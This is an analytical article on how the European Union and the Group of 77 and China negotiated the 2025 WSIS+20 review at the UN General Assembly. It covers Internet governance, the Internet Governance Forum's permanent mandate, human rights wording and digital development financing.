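# European Union and Group of 77 positions in the WSIS+20 review negotiations

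## How the WSIS+20 review was negotiated

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is a United Nations process on the Internet and digital development. It began with two summits, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and every ten years the UN General Assembly reviews how governments and UN agencies have carried out the summits' decisions. The second review, WSIS+20, took up most of 2025. It ended on 17 December, when the Assembly adopted resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote.

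The European Union (EU) and the Group of 77 and China (G77), through which most developing countries negotiate at the UN, did much of the arguing. The EU mostly defended existing arrangements, above all multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical bodies, academics and civil society take part in Internet policy alongside governments. The G77 wanted new money for digital infrastructure, easier access to technology and a larger role for governments. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) describes Western Europeans negotiating defensively while the G77 pushed for more fundamental reform. Both blocs also had to deal with the United States, which objected to large parts of the text for its own reasons.

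### What the summits decided and left open

The Geneva summit agreed on a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action. The plan divided the work into Action Lines, each covering a field such as infrastructure or capacity building. UN agencies lead the Action Lines, and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body that meets in Geneva, reviews progress across all of them.

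In 2003, governments could not agree on how to pay for closing the digital divide or on who should govern the Internet. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor at Aarhus, writes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* that a task force on finance led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which ended in 2009. He adds that a working group on Internet governance proposed a discussion forum and left the role of governments unresolved.

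The Tunis summit's main text, the Tunis Agenda, defined Internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles", and called for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that takes no binding decisions. Diplomats have disputed the Agenda's phrase "enhanced cooperation" ever since. Enhanced cooperation was meant to let governments act "on an equal footing" on international Internet policy while staying out of day-to-day technical operations. Two CSTD working groups later tried to settle what the phrase requires and produced only contested reports.

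The ten-year review in 2015 settled neither disagreement. It renewed the IGF's mandate until 2025, and in resolution 70/125 the General Assembly asked for another high-level meeting in 2025. When negotiators met for that review, the forum's mandate was about to expire and the two disagreements were twenty years old. They made the forum permanent.

Unlike their predecessors, the negotiators could also draw on the Global Digital Compact (GDC), an agreement on digital cooperation that the Assembly had adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. When delegations could not agree on new wording, they could copy the GDC's. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), an assessment by an advocacy group that coordinated civil society in the review, finds that the human rights language stayed at the baseline of earlier texts, including the GDC, and that the approach to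 artificial intelligence largely followed the GDC too. However, Russia rejected the GDC as a basis for the review, according to International IDEA's *A sigh of relief for democracies*, and by 2025 the United States opposed even references to it.

### How each bloc forms a position

The EU's 27 member states agree on a common position, which the EU delegation in New York then presents on their behalf. A 2011 General Assembly resolution lets EU representatives speak and submit proposals, but the EU has no vote. Other European governments, mainly candidates for EU membership, can align themselves with an EU statement, and the speaker then names them.

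Agreeing on a common position is harder for the G77, whose members make up about two-thirds of the General Assembly and range from India to Iran to small island states. A different country chairs the group each year and speaks for it; in 2025 that was Iraq. Another delegation may coordinate the group's internal negotiations on a particular issue, as Uganda did for the resolution that set the rules of the review. Because the common position must be one that no member will block, it tends to accumulate individual requests and leave out points on which members disagree. On human rights, for example, Global Partners Digital reports that some G77 states strongly opposed firmer language while others wanted more of it.

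Payne and McDonald think these divisions reduced the group's influence. The adoption meeting partly supports their view. Iraq delivered a joint statement, but India, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria each made a separate statement as well, and those four wanted different things.

### Reading a negotiating text

Paragraph 3 of the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025), the first full version of the outcome document, opens with "We reaffirm the value and principles of multi-stakeholder cooperation and engagement". In its marked-up copy (2025), the G77 put square brackets around "reaffirm" and "and principles", added "acknowledge" after the first bracketed word, and inserted "multilateral and" before "multi-stakeholder". Further down, it changed "Governments, the private sector" to "Governments, supported by the private sector".

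Brackets mark words that at least one delegation does not accept. The edits here are small, but together they would have turned a partnership into an arrangement in which governments lead and others assist. The edits failed, and paragraph 3 of the adopted text opens exactly as the zero draft did.

The G77 inserted a paragraph "3bis" below it. Delegations number additions this way (*bis* is Latin for "twice", and the next addition would be "ter") so that the rest of the draft keeps its numbering. The new paragraph copies and cites paragraphs 68 and 69 of the Tunis Agenda, including the passage on enhanced cooperation. This is an appeal to "agreed language". Governments accepted these words once, so they should find them hard to refuse now.

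The G77 also appealed to agreed language over unilateral coercive measures, its term for economic sanctions that states impose without UN authority. In its *General Comments by the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025), the group complained that the zero draft left out the rejection of such measures that WSIS texts had contained since Geneva. At the adoption meeting, Israel's delegate called agreed language an "overused argument" and said that the UN was no longer the organisation of ten or twenty years ago.

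The blocs barely differed on some additions. The G77 wanted a paragraph 2bis on the sovereign equality of states. The European Union's markup of the zero draft (2025) also contains a new sentence on the subject, "We reaffirm the principle of the sovereign equality of all States", which opens paragraph 4 of the resolution.

A "reserve" means a delegation has not accepted a passage and may come back to it. The G77 wrote "G77 reserve" beside a clause on sexual and gender-based violence. The United States' markup (2025), dated 21 October, has "USA reserve" after paragraph 2, in which governments reaffirm the Geneva and Tunis documents.

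Much of the bargaining is over verbs. To "reaffirm" a text is to renew a commitment to it, to "welcome" something is to approve of it, and to "recall" it is little more than to mention it. An Assembly decision of 2001 specifies that "note" and "take note of" signal neither approval nor disapproval. The preamble of the zero draft had "Reaffirming the Pact for the Future", together with the GDC. The United States replaced the verb with "Recalling". The final preamble has "Welcoming the convening of the Summit of the Future", the 2024 meeting that adopted both texts. Governments thus approve of the meeting having taken place, and the GDC appears only as one of the Pact's unnamed "annexes".

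### Ten months of drafting

The review needed rules first. The ambassadors of Lithuania and Kenya drafted a modalities resolution and put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed if no state objects before a deadline. Veni (2025), in a mailing-list post of 11 March, reported that nobody had broken the silence, so the rules of 2015 would apply again. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) at the adoption called this a "technical rollover". The result was resolution 79/277. (The outcome document dates it 27 March; the G77 dated its speech two days earlier.)

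Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, stayed on for the review itself, and Suela Janina of Albania replaced her Lithuanian colleague. From April they were the review's co-facilitators, the ambassadors who run the talks and draft the text. Kenya belongs to the G77, and Albania is a candidate for EU membership. At the first preparatory meeting, on 28 May, the G77 asked for technology on "preferential and concessional terms" and for respect for digital sovereignty.

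In June, the co-facilitators published an Elements Paper, which governments and other participants discussed at the IGF in Norway and at the WSIS Forum in Geneva. The zero draft followed on 29 August and drew more than 100 written comments.

Delegations had mostly sent in comments, and the co-facilitators had chosen what to use. At the second preparatory meeting, on 15 October, the G77 asked for "textual negotiations", in which states work through the wording together. It also asked for flexible dates, because its experts were busy with the Assembly's economic committee and the COP30 climate conference.

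Revision 1 came out on 7 November. On 17 November a co-facilitator told UN agencies that negotiations in New York would start two days later (ITU, 2025). Revision 2 followed on 3 December (Carvell, 2025). On 8 December Janina assured companies and civil society groups that the co-facilitators were still in "listening mode", but the final talks opened the next morning without those groups.

### The last week

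Governments met at UN headquarters from 9 December. Kleinwächter wrote in CircleID that most seemed fairly content with Revision 2 until they began to read it line by line. By 11 December, most of its 127 paragraphs were in brackets.

That evening the co-facilitators issued Revision 3 (2025), stamped 8 p.m., under a silence procedure. When the group met again on Friday at 3 p.m., "a handful of governments" had broken the silence and 55 paragraphs were in dispute. The United States said it could not support the document.

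Kleinwächter does not name the handful of governments that objected, and neither does Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, which gives the same sequence of events. The differences between Revision 3 and Revision 4 (2025), dated 13 December, offer some indirect evidence of who they were, because the co-facilitators spent the weekend in bilateral talks with those governments.

Some changes favored the G77. Paragraph 5 gained a reference to "countries and territories under foreign occupation", and paragraph 24 gained references to people of African descent and local communities, all of which were among the G77's additions to the zero draft. Other changes went against the group. The text went from "Welcoming" to "Recalling" the 2025 UN conference on financing for development in Seville, and paragraph 5 lost a promise to ensure that developing countries are included in decision-making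 and standard-setting. The changes seem to reflect objections from at least two sides, probably G77 members and the United States, perhaps with other wealthy states. This is a guess, because no public record shows which government demanded which change.

Revision 4 met opposition too. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then worked out a compromise overnight, and delegations received it on Tuesday 16 December as the high-level meeting began. The G77, India, Iran and Israel complained afterwards that the final stage lacked transparency. The complaint is probably fair, since Iran and Israel rarely agree.

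### The United States and the dissociations

The United States had set out its position early, in a statement to the CSTD on 9 April titled *Review of the 20-year implementation of WSIS outcomes* (2025). It said it would no longer routinely reaffirm the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it opposed regulation centred on the UN. It also wanted the Action Lines left unchanged and the IGF extended, which put it close to the EU on Internet governance. It then voted against the CSTD's resolution on the review.

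The October markup went much further than the April statement. American negotiators bracketed all of the sections on the digital economy and on social and economic development. They replaced "digital divides" with "issues with digital access" and "a gender perspective" with "the perspective of women and girls". Payne and McDonald noted how often the United States and Russia objected to similar paragraphs.

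After Revision 3, the US government indicated it would probably call for a vote. The text would almost certainly have passed, given the G77's numbers, but governments could no longer have presented it as a consensus text. A group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The US delegation stayed silent until Wednesday afternoon, when it announced shortly before the decision that it would not ask for a vote.

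A state that dislikes part of a text can let the text pass and put its objection on record. It can dissociate itself from a passage, which means it does not join the consensus on those words. It can also take the milder step of entering a reservation or stating how it will interpret a term. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) contains examples of all three. The United States, Israel and Saudi Arabia spoke before the adoption, and the other states that made such statements spoke after it.

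| State | Form | Target |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dissociation | Any language contrary to its stated positions, which cover the GDC, gender, climate change, hate speech and sanctions, among other subjects |
| Israel | Dissociation | "Foreign occupation" in paragraph 5 |
| Russia | Dissociation ("not bound") | Paragraphs 77, 78 and 119, over information integrity and the digital role of the UN human rights office |
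| Argentina | Dissociation | The 2030 Agenda, the Pact for the Future, the GDC, gender, disinformation and hate speech |
| Iran | Dissociation | The human rights section; paragraphs 11, 38 and 79 |
| Saudi Arabia | Reservation | Paragraphs 11, 38 and 79; the term "community networks" |
| Ukraine | Reservation | Paragraph 52, on unilateral economic measures |
| Nigeria | Interpretation | Sexual and gender-based violence and reproductive health, to be read in line with national law and norms |

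The dissociations do not alter the resolution. UN agencies still have to carry out the tasks in it, and it created no legal duties for states to escape. But the dissociations weaken its use as a standard for judging governments. Payne and McDonald see part of the document's value in giving others a concrete text to point to when a government departs from its commitments, and they think the dissociations put that value in question. If anyone cites the human rights section to Iran, it can reply that it dissociated itself from that section. The American dissociation is the most damaging in this respect because it lists no paragraphs, apart from a comment on paragraph 5, so the United States can decide later what it covers. Within weeks, the United States also announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, which Payne and McDonald say include the UN department that administers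 the IGF.

Dissociations also weaken the text as agreed language for later negotiations, starting with the 2027 review of the GDC. Omissions can matter there too. The G77 did not dissociate itself from any part of the document, but it regretted that the document left out "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that states with greater means have greater obligations. India called the omission "a dangerous precedent" and promised to oppose it in future processes.

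## Internet governance and human rights

The IGF's mandate ran out at the end of 2025, so the review had to decide the forum's future. The forum cannot make binding decisions, but its 2025 meeting in Norway drew over 9,000 participants to more than 260 sessions, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). The EU wanted to make the forum permanent. The G77 withheld its agreement and pressed for a larger role for governments both inside and outside the forum.

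### The EU's plan and the G77's reserve

In a non-paper (an informal, non-binding proposal) of 24 July 2025, the EU (2025) called for a permanent mandate for the IGF, with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) remaining its host, and for a Director who would follow up on the forum's work and represent it. Funding would come from voluntary donations and the UN's regular budget, which member states finance through compulsory contributions. The regular-budget share would come from "reallocation of existing funds", so member states would not have had to pay more, but other UN activities would have had to shrink.

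The EU's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025), a longer submission dated the next day, adds that the IGF's mandate should become permanent "without reopening it". Renegotiating the mandate would have given governments a chance to narrow the IGF's tasks, which are listed in paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda. The EU said it would oppose any attempt to replace the IGF with a "government-led" version.

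In its October markup of the zero draft, the G77 placed reserves on three paragraphs about the forum: 115, which made it permanent; 116, which had it report its outcomes to other UN bodies; and 118, which strengthened its secretariat. The group gave no reasons. A reserve withholds agreement without rejecting the text, and the rest of the markup suggests that the G77 did not want to close the forum. It added to paragraph 115 that "provisions should be taken forward to that end", and in paragraph 114 it asked for "more sustainable funding". It also toned down the praise in paragraph 113, changing "welcome" to "note" three times. Most likely, the members had not yet agreed among themselves, or they were withholding agreement on permanence to trade it later, probably for progress on enhanced cooperation.

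### Enhanced cooperation and the word "multilateral"

The G77 repeatedly invoked the Tunis Agenda's passage on enhanced cooperation, paragraphs 68 to 71, in its markup. In paragraph 119bis, it complained that all progress "has been blocked" for two decades. The Tunis summit had promised a discussion forum open to everyone, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and a process in which governments would make international Internet policy as equals. The IGF has met every year since 2006, but the process never got under way. Making the IGF permanent would fulfil only the first promise. Iran made this argument at the adoption meeting, saying that the outcome document treats the IGF "as a substitute rather than a complement".

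The EU replied that the problem behind the phrase no longer existed. In 2005, ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the Internet's domain names under a contract with the US government, which gave the United States an authority over the naming system that no other government had. The United States gave up that role in 2016, in the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) transition. The EU said this "arguably rendered the original argument for this term obsolete". It also pointed out that two CSTD working groups had failed to agree on what the term meant.

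The EU's own definition had governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all cooperating "on equal footing". This made the other groups equal to governments, which is close to the opposite of what the G77 had in mind. The Tunis Agenda uses nearly the same words, but to make governments equal to one another.

The EU has the stronger argument on the grievance of 2005, but by 2025 the G77 had different grievances. In its markup, the G77 objects that sanctions cut whole populations off from platforms and Internet services, and it wants large technology companies to answer to national regulators. The IANA transition addresses neither concern. However, the G77's paragraph 109bis would apply enhanced cooperation to "any issue related to digital world", while the Tunis passage it cites covers only public policy on the Internet. The group's claim that governments already agreed to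 its demands in 2005 therefore becomes weaker as it asks for more under this heading.

The EU wanted to remove the word "multilateral", which means among governments, from the Elements Paper's description of Internet governance as "multilateral and democratic". It argued that this description departed from the established consensus. That is only partly true, since the Geneva Declaration of 2003 calls for multilateral management of the Internet. The EU asked the co-facilitators to copy in full the paragraph of the more recent Global Digital Compact that describes Internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature".

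The zero draft included language meant to satisfy both sides. Paragraph 104 referred to "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes" and rejected "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures", a phrase very close to one in the EU's submission. The G77 put brackets around "state-controlled" and inserted, in two places, a sentence on the "sovereign right of States to determine their national rules for Internet usage".

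Paragraph 91 of the resolution repeats a paragraph of the Global Digital Compact word for word, as the EU had asked. It ends by saying that Internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", but the resolution does not define enhanced cooperation. Paragraph 92 only recalls the second working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which produced no recommendations. Neither paragraph starts a new process. The Internet governance section no longer contains the word "multilateral", but it also omits the rejection of state-controlled architectures and the G77's sentence on sovereign rights. It does not mention the IANA transition.

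### What the resolution decides about the forum

Paragraph 99 makes the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations". The zero draft went no further, but the final version adds that DESA will host the secretariat, "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources", in line with UN budgetary procedures. This gives the EU most of what it asked for, although the paragraph does not explicitly provide for regular-budget funding. Paragraph 100 keeps the provision for reporting to other UN bodies, on which the G77 had entered a reserve. Paragraph 103 keeps the call for a stronger secretariat and replaces a vague invitation to the Secretary-General to "make proposals" on funding with a request for one proposal during the General Assembly's eightieth session.

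The G77 gained a new clause in paragraph 101. The zero draft had already asked the forum to broaden participation, including by governments of developing countries. The final text adds that the forum should work on setting up "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, explains that some governments saw a governmental segment as an answer to the old call for enhanced cooperation. Others feared that it would change the character of the forum, even though parliamentarians already have their own track there. The compromise is weak for the G77 because the forum only has to work on establishing the dialogue, and all other stakeholders may take part. The G77 said afterwards that it regretted the weakening of this language.

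The dialogue may become even weaker in practice. In April 2026 DESA convened experts in New York to discuss how to carry out the new mandate. Their summary report, the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), suggests that the "Government Dialogue" could adapt existing formats, such as the ministerial sessions that host countries already organise, "rather than a new track". Governments would advise on what they need from it. If the forum follows this advice, the G77 will have secured a renamed version of a format that existed before the review.

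The EU's July non-paper proposed "Multistakeholder Governance Labs", groups within the IGF that would try out ways of handling new technologies. The resolution does not mention them, but the experts' report suggests a one-year pilot of "policy labs". At a European Internet governance conference a month later, Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission called for such labs, according to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 discusses implementation challenges after WSIS+20 review* (2026).

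### Paying for a permanent forum

Shortly before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the UN Secretariat told delegates what the decisions on the IGF would cost. According to the Digital Watch transcript, DESA would need six posts and $1,266,400, out of a UN-wide total of about $1.43 million. The most senior post is a D-1, the lower of the UN's two director grades, so the forum may get the Director the EU sought even though the resolution does not mention one. The Secretariat added that it could carry out these tasks only if the UN had enough cash.

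The timing was bad because the Assembly's budget committee soon afterwards approved $3.45 billion for 2026, largely following the Secretary-General's proposal to cut funding by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent, according to UN Press' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. By April 2026 the experts in New York expected regular-budget support for the IGF to be "partial". They wrote that most of the money for staff, premises and activities would still come from other sources, and they recommended seeking more donors among telecommunications and technology companies.

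The Secretary-General was due to submit his funding proposal before the eightieth session ended in September 2026, but it is unclear whether he did. The Internet Governance Forum will hold its first annual meeting under the permanent mandate in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* (2026).

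### Whether permanence helps the forum

Many supporters of multistakeholder governance celebrated the decision. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit that helps fund the IGF, called it "a significant victory" (Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*).

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that supports governance by non-state actors, disagrees. His group had wanted to end WSIS and detach the IGF from the UN, so that it could operate alongside ICANN and the other organisations that Internet engineers and companies built for themselves. He thinks the UN has instead absorbed the forum and made it "an official function of the UN bureaucracy". He points out that companies, engineers and users were governing the Internet before WSIS began, and that WSIS started as an attempt by governments to reassert control.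 He does not say whether the forum will make the UN more open to groups other than governments or the UN will make Internet governance more intergovernmental.

Mueller also gives the other side's argument that governments may take the IGF more seriously if it is a permanent part of the UN, and that large technology companies may then come to meet the governments. He even thinks the dialogue among governments is "not a bad idea, if it works as intended", because officials would have to discuss their positions with everyone else.

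His objection somewhat overstates the change. The IGF was never independent. The UN Secretary-General convened it, DESA hosted it, and in 2025 the Secretary-General appointed all 40 members of the group that plans its programme. The resolution removes the risk, which arose every five or ten years, that governments would let the mandate lapse. Funding is a better reason to worry. Only governments vote on the UN's regular budget, so the more the forum relies on it, the more easily they can put financial pressure on the forum without debating its mandate. For now, donors are still expected to provide most of the money, which limits that danger but leaves the existing risk that they will lose interest.

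### What each side wanted on human rights

The EU wanted new commitments on human rights. In another non-paper of 24 July, it called for "stronger and unprecedented safeguards" against Internet shutdowns, mass surveillance and censorship (EU, 2025). It wanted human rights to apply throughout a technology's life cycle, from design to use. It also wanted governments to recognise a role in WSIS for the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which would "respond to human rights violations linked to the use of digital technologies".

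The co-facilitators used some of this wording in the zero draft. Paragraph 90, on journalists, whistleblowers and human rights defenders, repeats three sentences from the EU's non-paper almost word for word.

The G77 did not answer with edits. Above the human rights section, its markup has a list of five points headed "The group's position", and the paragraphs underneath stand almost exactly as in the zero draft. The group wanted:

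- a balanced approach, in line with the ten-year review of 2015
- the right to development as a core element of the section
- the 2015 text as the baseline for the wording
- a balanced treatment of emerging issues, which the group was "still discussing"
- some mention of the impact of unilateral coercive measures

This suggests the group could agree on a starting point and little else, which fits Global Partners Digital's account of G77 members pushing for opposing positions. Elsewhere in the markup, the group did qualify the commitment to human rights. It wanted paragraph 1 to promise respect for them "in a manner consistent with different national rules and regulations", and it added a similar phrase to paragraph 9. The human rights section of the resolution has no such qualifier.

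The resolution's human rights section includes some of what each bloc wanted. Paragraph 69 includes the right to development, as did the zero draft. Paragraph 70 commits governments to uphold international law, including human rights law, "throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies". Sanctions appear in a different part of the resolution.

### How the human rights wording changed

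Four paragraphs of the zero draft show what happened to the EU's more specific demands.

| Zero draft | Resolution | Weakened or dropped | Kept, added or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84, on OHCHR's advice | 72 | "Acknowledge" became "note"; the "advisory service on human rights in the digital space" went | The limits "upon request", "within existing mandate" and "with voluntary resources" went too |
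| 88, on restrictions | 76 | "Arbitrary or unlawful surveillance or online censorship" | Shutdowns, no longer as an example of "undue restrictions"; "measures that target Internet access" |
| 90, on journalists and activists | 77 | "Whistleblowers, human rights defenders"; concern about threats to journalists | A call to strengthen "independent and public media" |
| 130, on OHCHR and the Action Lines | 112 | A call on OHCHR "to play a part" became a reminder that it "continues to contribute" | The role still covers every Action Line |

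The loss of human rights language is clearest in paragraph 77. The paragraph no longer names human rights defenders and covers them only as "other civil society actors", a term that a government can more easily read as excluding the people it is prosecuting. It also no longer includes the EU's sentence that digital transformation must "uphold and advance, not restrict" rights.

The changes to paragraph 76 are more mixed. The human rights section no longer mentions online censorship. But the zero draft had asked states to refrain from "undue restrictions, such as Internet shutdowns", so a government could have argued that its own shutdown was not undue. The final wording leaves less room for that argument. Surveillance moved to paragraph 74, where "deep concern" became "concern". That paragraph still limits surveillance technologies to uses that are legal, necessary and proportionate, whereas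 the zero draft applied that test only to "targeted" surveillance. However, paragraph 75, which sets out when the law may limit rights in general, lost a reference to the same three principles.

OHCHR's role is also ambiguous. "Note" is a neutral verb, and paragraph 112 gives the office no new task. The zero draft named it as a possible member of UNGIS, the group that coordinates UN agencies' work on WSIS, but the resolution names no new members. However, the resolution omits the earlier limits on the office's advice, and the phrase "continues to contribute" presents its part in the Action Lines as established.

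No public source shows which governments asked for these changes. In its October markup, the G77 did not change paragraphs 84, 88 and 90, and it bracketed paragraph 130 only to move it to the human rights section. Iran later complained that others had refused the G77's consensus wording for paragraph 72, which the group had taken from the GDC. Iran did not quote that wording, but if it resembled the zero draft's, the G77 may have wanted to keep the limits on OHCHR.

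OHCHR will have trouble carrying out even the role it has. Global Partners Digital notes that the resolution gives the office no additional resources. In September 2025, the Secretary-General proposed cutting 105 of its posts. According to IDPC's *UN80 reform* (2026), a committee endorsed and expanded his proposal, and the budget that states approved for 2026 largely follows the committee's advice.

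### Reservations on rights and gender

The G77 reserved its position on sexual and gender-based violence in October, but the text still covers the subject. Under paragraph 79, governments "must urgently counter and address" such violence when technology causes or amplifies it. G77 members that could not accept this then objected individually. Saudi Arabia argued that gender-based violence and reproductive health fall outside the scope of WSIS, and that the text cites conventions the country has not joined.

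Iran went furthest, dissociating itself from the whole human rights section and arguing that neither the Geneva nor the Tunis phase of WSIS was meant to establish a human rights pillar. It also specifically said it would not follow paragraph 76, on internet shutdowns, where the paragraph conflicts with national law.

Russia objected to giving OHCHR a digital mandate because the office was not among the UN bodies originally assigned to carry out the summit's decisions. According to the automatic transcript, Russia dissociated itself from paragraph 119 on these grounds, but the number may be a transcription error, since OHCHR is mentioned in paragraph 112 and not in 119.

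### The EU's verdict

The European Commission welcomed the resolution as a forward-looking framework for the next decade. CADE's *EU welcomes adoption of WSIS+20 document* summarises its reasons: human rights apply online as they do offline, the multistakeholder model is stronger, and the IGF has a permanent mandate. The Commission's satisfaction seems justified on Internet governance, where the EU got what it had asked for on the forum, its host and the GDC paragraph. The human rights principle it praised, however, was already in the zero draft and in earlier UN resolutions. Apart from firmer wording on shutdowns, the resolution mostly leaves out the "unprecedented" safeguards that the EU had called for in July.

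## Financing, technology transfer and capacity building

In high-income countries, 94 per cent of people use the Internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries and fewer than 20 per cent in some countries. Paragraph 21 of the resolution cites these figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The G77 wanted richer countries to help close this gap, and most of its demands on money, technology and skills follow from that.

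The resolution's figures on Internet access are slightly inconsistent. According to paragraph 16, a third of the world's population has no access, but according to paragraph 20, 74 per cent of people use the Internet, which leaves only about a quarter offline. The likely cause is an incomplete update. The zero draft had put Internet use at "more than 67 per cent", which is consistent with a third being offline, and the G77 asked in its markup where the data came from. By Revision 2 the co-facilitators had switched to newer ITU figures but left "a third" unchanged.

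The G77 also wanted to measure the gap in internet use between developed and developing countries. Its markup compares developed countries, where 90 per cent of people are online, with developing countries, where 57 per cent are. This gap is smaller than the one between income groups, but it is between the G77's members and the countries from which the group wanted money. The resolution compares income groups instead and never mentions developed countries as a group.

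### What the G77 asked for

The table lists the main demands under the paragraph numbers of the G77's markup.

| G77 paragraph | Demand | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 18bis | A UN mechanism to monitor progress and mobilise resources for closing digital divides | No such mechanism |
| 27septies | A proposal from the Secretary-General for a dedicated global fund under the UN | No fund and no request for a proposal |
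| 50bis | Long-term, low-interest funds for digital infrastructure | A general call on lenders, in 66 |
| 50ter | "Common but differentiated responsibilities" | Absent |
| 60 | Technology on concessional, preferential terms | "Mutually agreed terms", in 51 and 62 |
| 71sexies | The 0.7 per cent aid target, debt relief and a Digital Solidarity Fund | All three absent |
| 76sexies | Recommendations from UNGIS on making better use of financial mechanisms | An internal task force, in 67 |

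Some of the G77's wording reached the resolution. The G77's paragraph 18bis opens by making the closing of digital divides "between and within developed and developing countries" a core priority, and paragraph 16 of the resolution has nearly the same sentence without the reference to developed and developing countries. In paragraph 71sexies, the G77 asked "developed countries and international financial organisations" to include digital technology in their work programmes. In paragraph 66 of the resolution, governments ask the same of "international financial organizations and development partners". The co-facilitators accepted much of the G77's description of the problem but did not name the states it held responsible.

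The global fund was a late addition. The Group of 77 and China's *WSIS+20 Review Elements Paper* (2025), which contains the group's edits of 25 July, mentions only one fund in its financing section, for AI. By October the group wanted a fund for digital development in general, but asked only that the Secretary-General submit a proposal at the Assembly's eighty-first session. It gave no amount and did not say who would pay.

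The Digital Solidarity Fund was an older idea. Paragraph 71sexies copies much of the "Digital Solidarity Agenda" that governments adopted in Geneva in 2003. In it, they urged developed countries to work towards giving 0.7 per cent of their gross national product in aid, including 0.15 to 0.20 per cent to the least developed countries, and called for considering a voluntary fund. Under the Tunis wording that the G77 copied, the fund would seek new voluntary sources of money, spend it mainly on urgent local needs and complement existing finance. Kleinwächter recounts that the fund was set up but ended in 2009.

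The G77 thus asked governments to consider creating a fund like the one they had already created, which no longer exists. UNGIS had also recalled that fund, but it asked governments to take account of lessons from past mechanisms, according to CADE. The G77's markup includes no such lessons, the most obvious being that a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its donors are willing to support it. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, makes a similar point about the whole process, saying that governments agreed on a vision in 2003 and 2005 but did not commit to financing it.

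### The EU's roadmaps

According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the EU and others focused on better coordinating and using existing finance. The European Union's *EU Non-Paper on Strengthening WSIS to Address Digital Divides* (2025) proposes roadmaps. It mentions neither a sum of money nor Global Gateway, the EU's own existing programme for infrastructure investment abroad.

Under this plan, the UN agencies that lead the Action Lines would compare each line with the Sustainable Development Goals and GDC commitments to find gaps and overlaps, then propose specific actions with deadlines. UNGIS would coordinate the work, so the plan needed no new body. The EU expected savings from less duplication. It wanted the IGF community to validate the finished roadmaps in 2026, before they went to the CSTD in 2027.

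Paragraph 113 of the resolution adopts the proposal in wording close to the EU's. The EU had suggested "targeted implementation roadmaps linking WSIS Action Lines to relevant SDG targets and GDC commitments". Governments asked for "targeted and result-oriented implementation road maps" that make the same links, and kept the 2027 date. They dropped the IGF's role in validating and reviewing the roadmaps and added "potential targets, indicators and metrics". The addition provides no funding, but it may be useful to the G77 because a roadmap with numbers would make it easier to show which promises lack money.

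Under paragraph 122, UNGIS also has to write a joint roadmap for WSIS and the GDC as a whole. The roadmap was due a month before the CSTD's April session. When UNGIS members met on 10 February 2026, a small group led by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's commission for Western Asia was still developing initial ideas, according to UNGIS (2026).

### From a task force for everyone to an internal one

The financing section of the zero draft consisted mostly of praise for private investment and calls for more of it, with no fund or task force. APC proposed adding to paragraph 72 a time-bound working group or task force that would map existing finance, suggest improvements or new mechanisms, and look at subjects such as fair taxation of the digital economy. The CSTD or the UN Development Programme could convene it. APC stressed that it was not asking for immediate pledges, which made the idea easier to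 accept than a fund.

Revision 1 contained a version of this idea, in which governments would invite the Secretary-General "to consider the establishment of a task force" on future financial mechanisms, involving all stakeholders and reporting to the General Assembly in 2026. Revision 2 added that he should do this "within existing mandates and resources" and build on existing initiatives.

Revision 3 changed the plan more than any other draft. It moved the task from the Secretary-General to ITU, as the secretariat of UNGIS, and made the task force "internal". It also moved the deadline from 2026 to 2027 and directed the report to the CSTD instead of the General Assembly. Companies, development banks and other outside groups would no longer take part by right, and the draft mentions them only as sources of "best practices".

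The G77 also made a gain in Revision 3, in which governments invite ITU to establish a task force rather than "consider" one. The task force must make "concrete recommendations" for developing countries and monitor financial commitments, although the resolution contains no specific commitments to monitor. Revision 4 then required the task force to complete its work by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with longer-term monitoring. Paragraph 67 of the resolution keeps both the monitoring role and the deadline.

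The United States opposed creating new mechanisms, and Global Partners Digital describes the final paragraph as a compromise between the US, G77 and EU positions. The compromise is nearer to the US and EU positions than to the G77's main demand. But it closely resembles the G77's more modest request in paragraph 76sexies, which asked UNGIS to recommend better uses of financial mechanisms and seems to have been a fallback.

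### Whether existing lenders are enough

There is a good case for working through existing lenders, because the World Bank and the regional development banks already have capital and staff, while a new UN fund would have to find donors after the previous one failed. Even the G77 wanted development banks to consider digital projects in their concessional lending (loans on easier terms than the market offers). A session at the WSIS Forum (2026) concluded that institutional investors and Africa's own lenders remain under-used. The continent's 11 multilateral financial institutions have combined balance sheets of about $70 billion.

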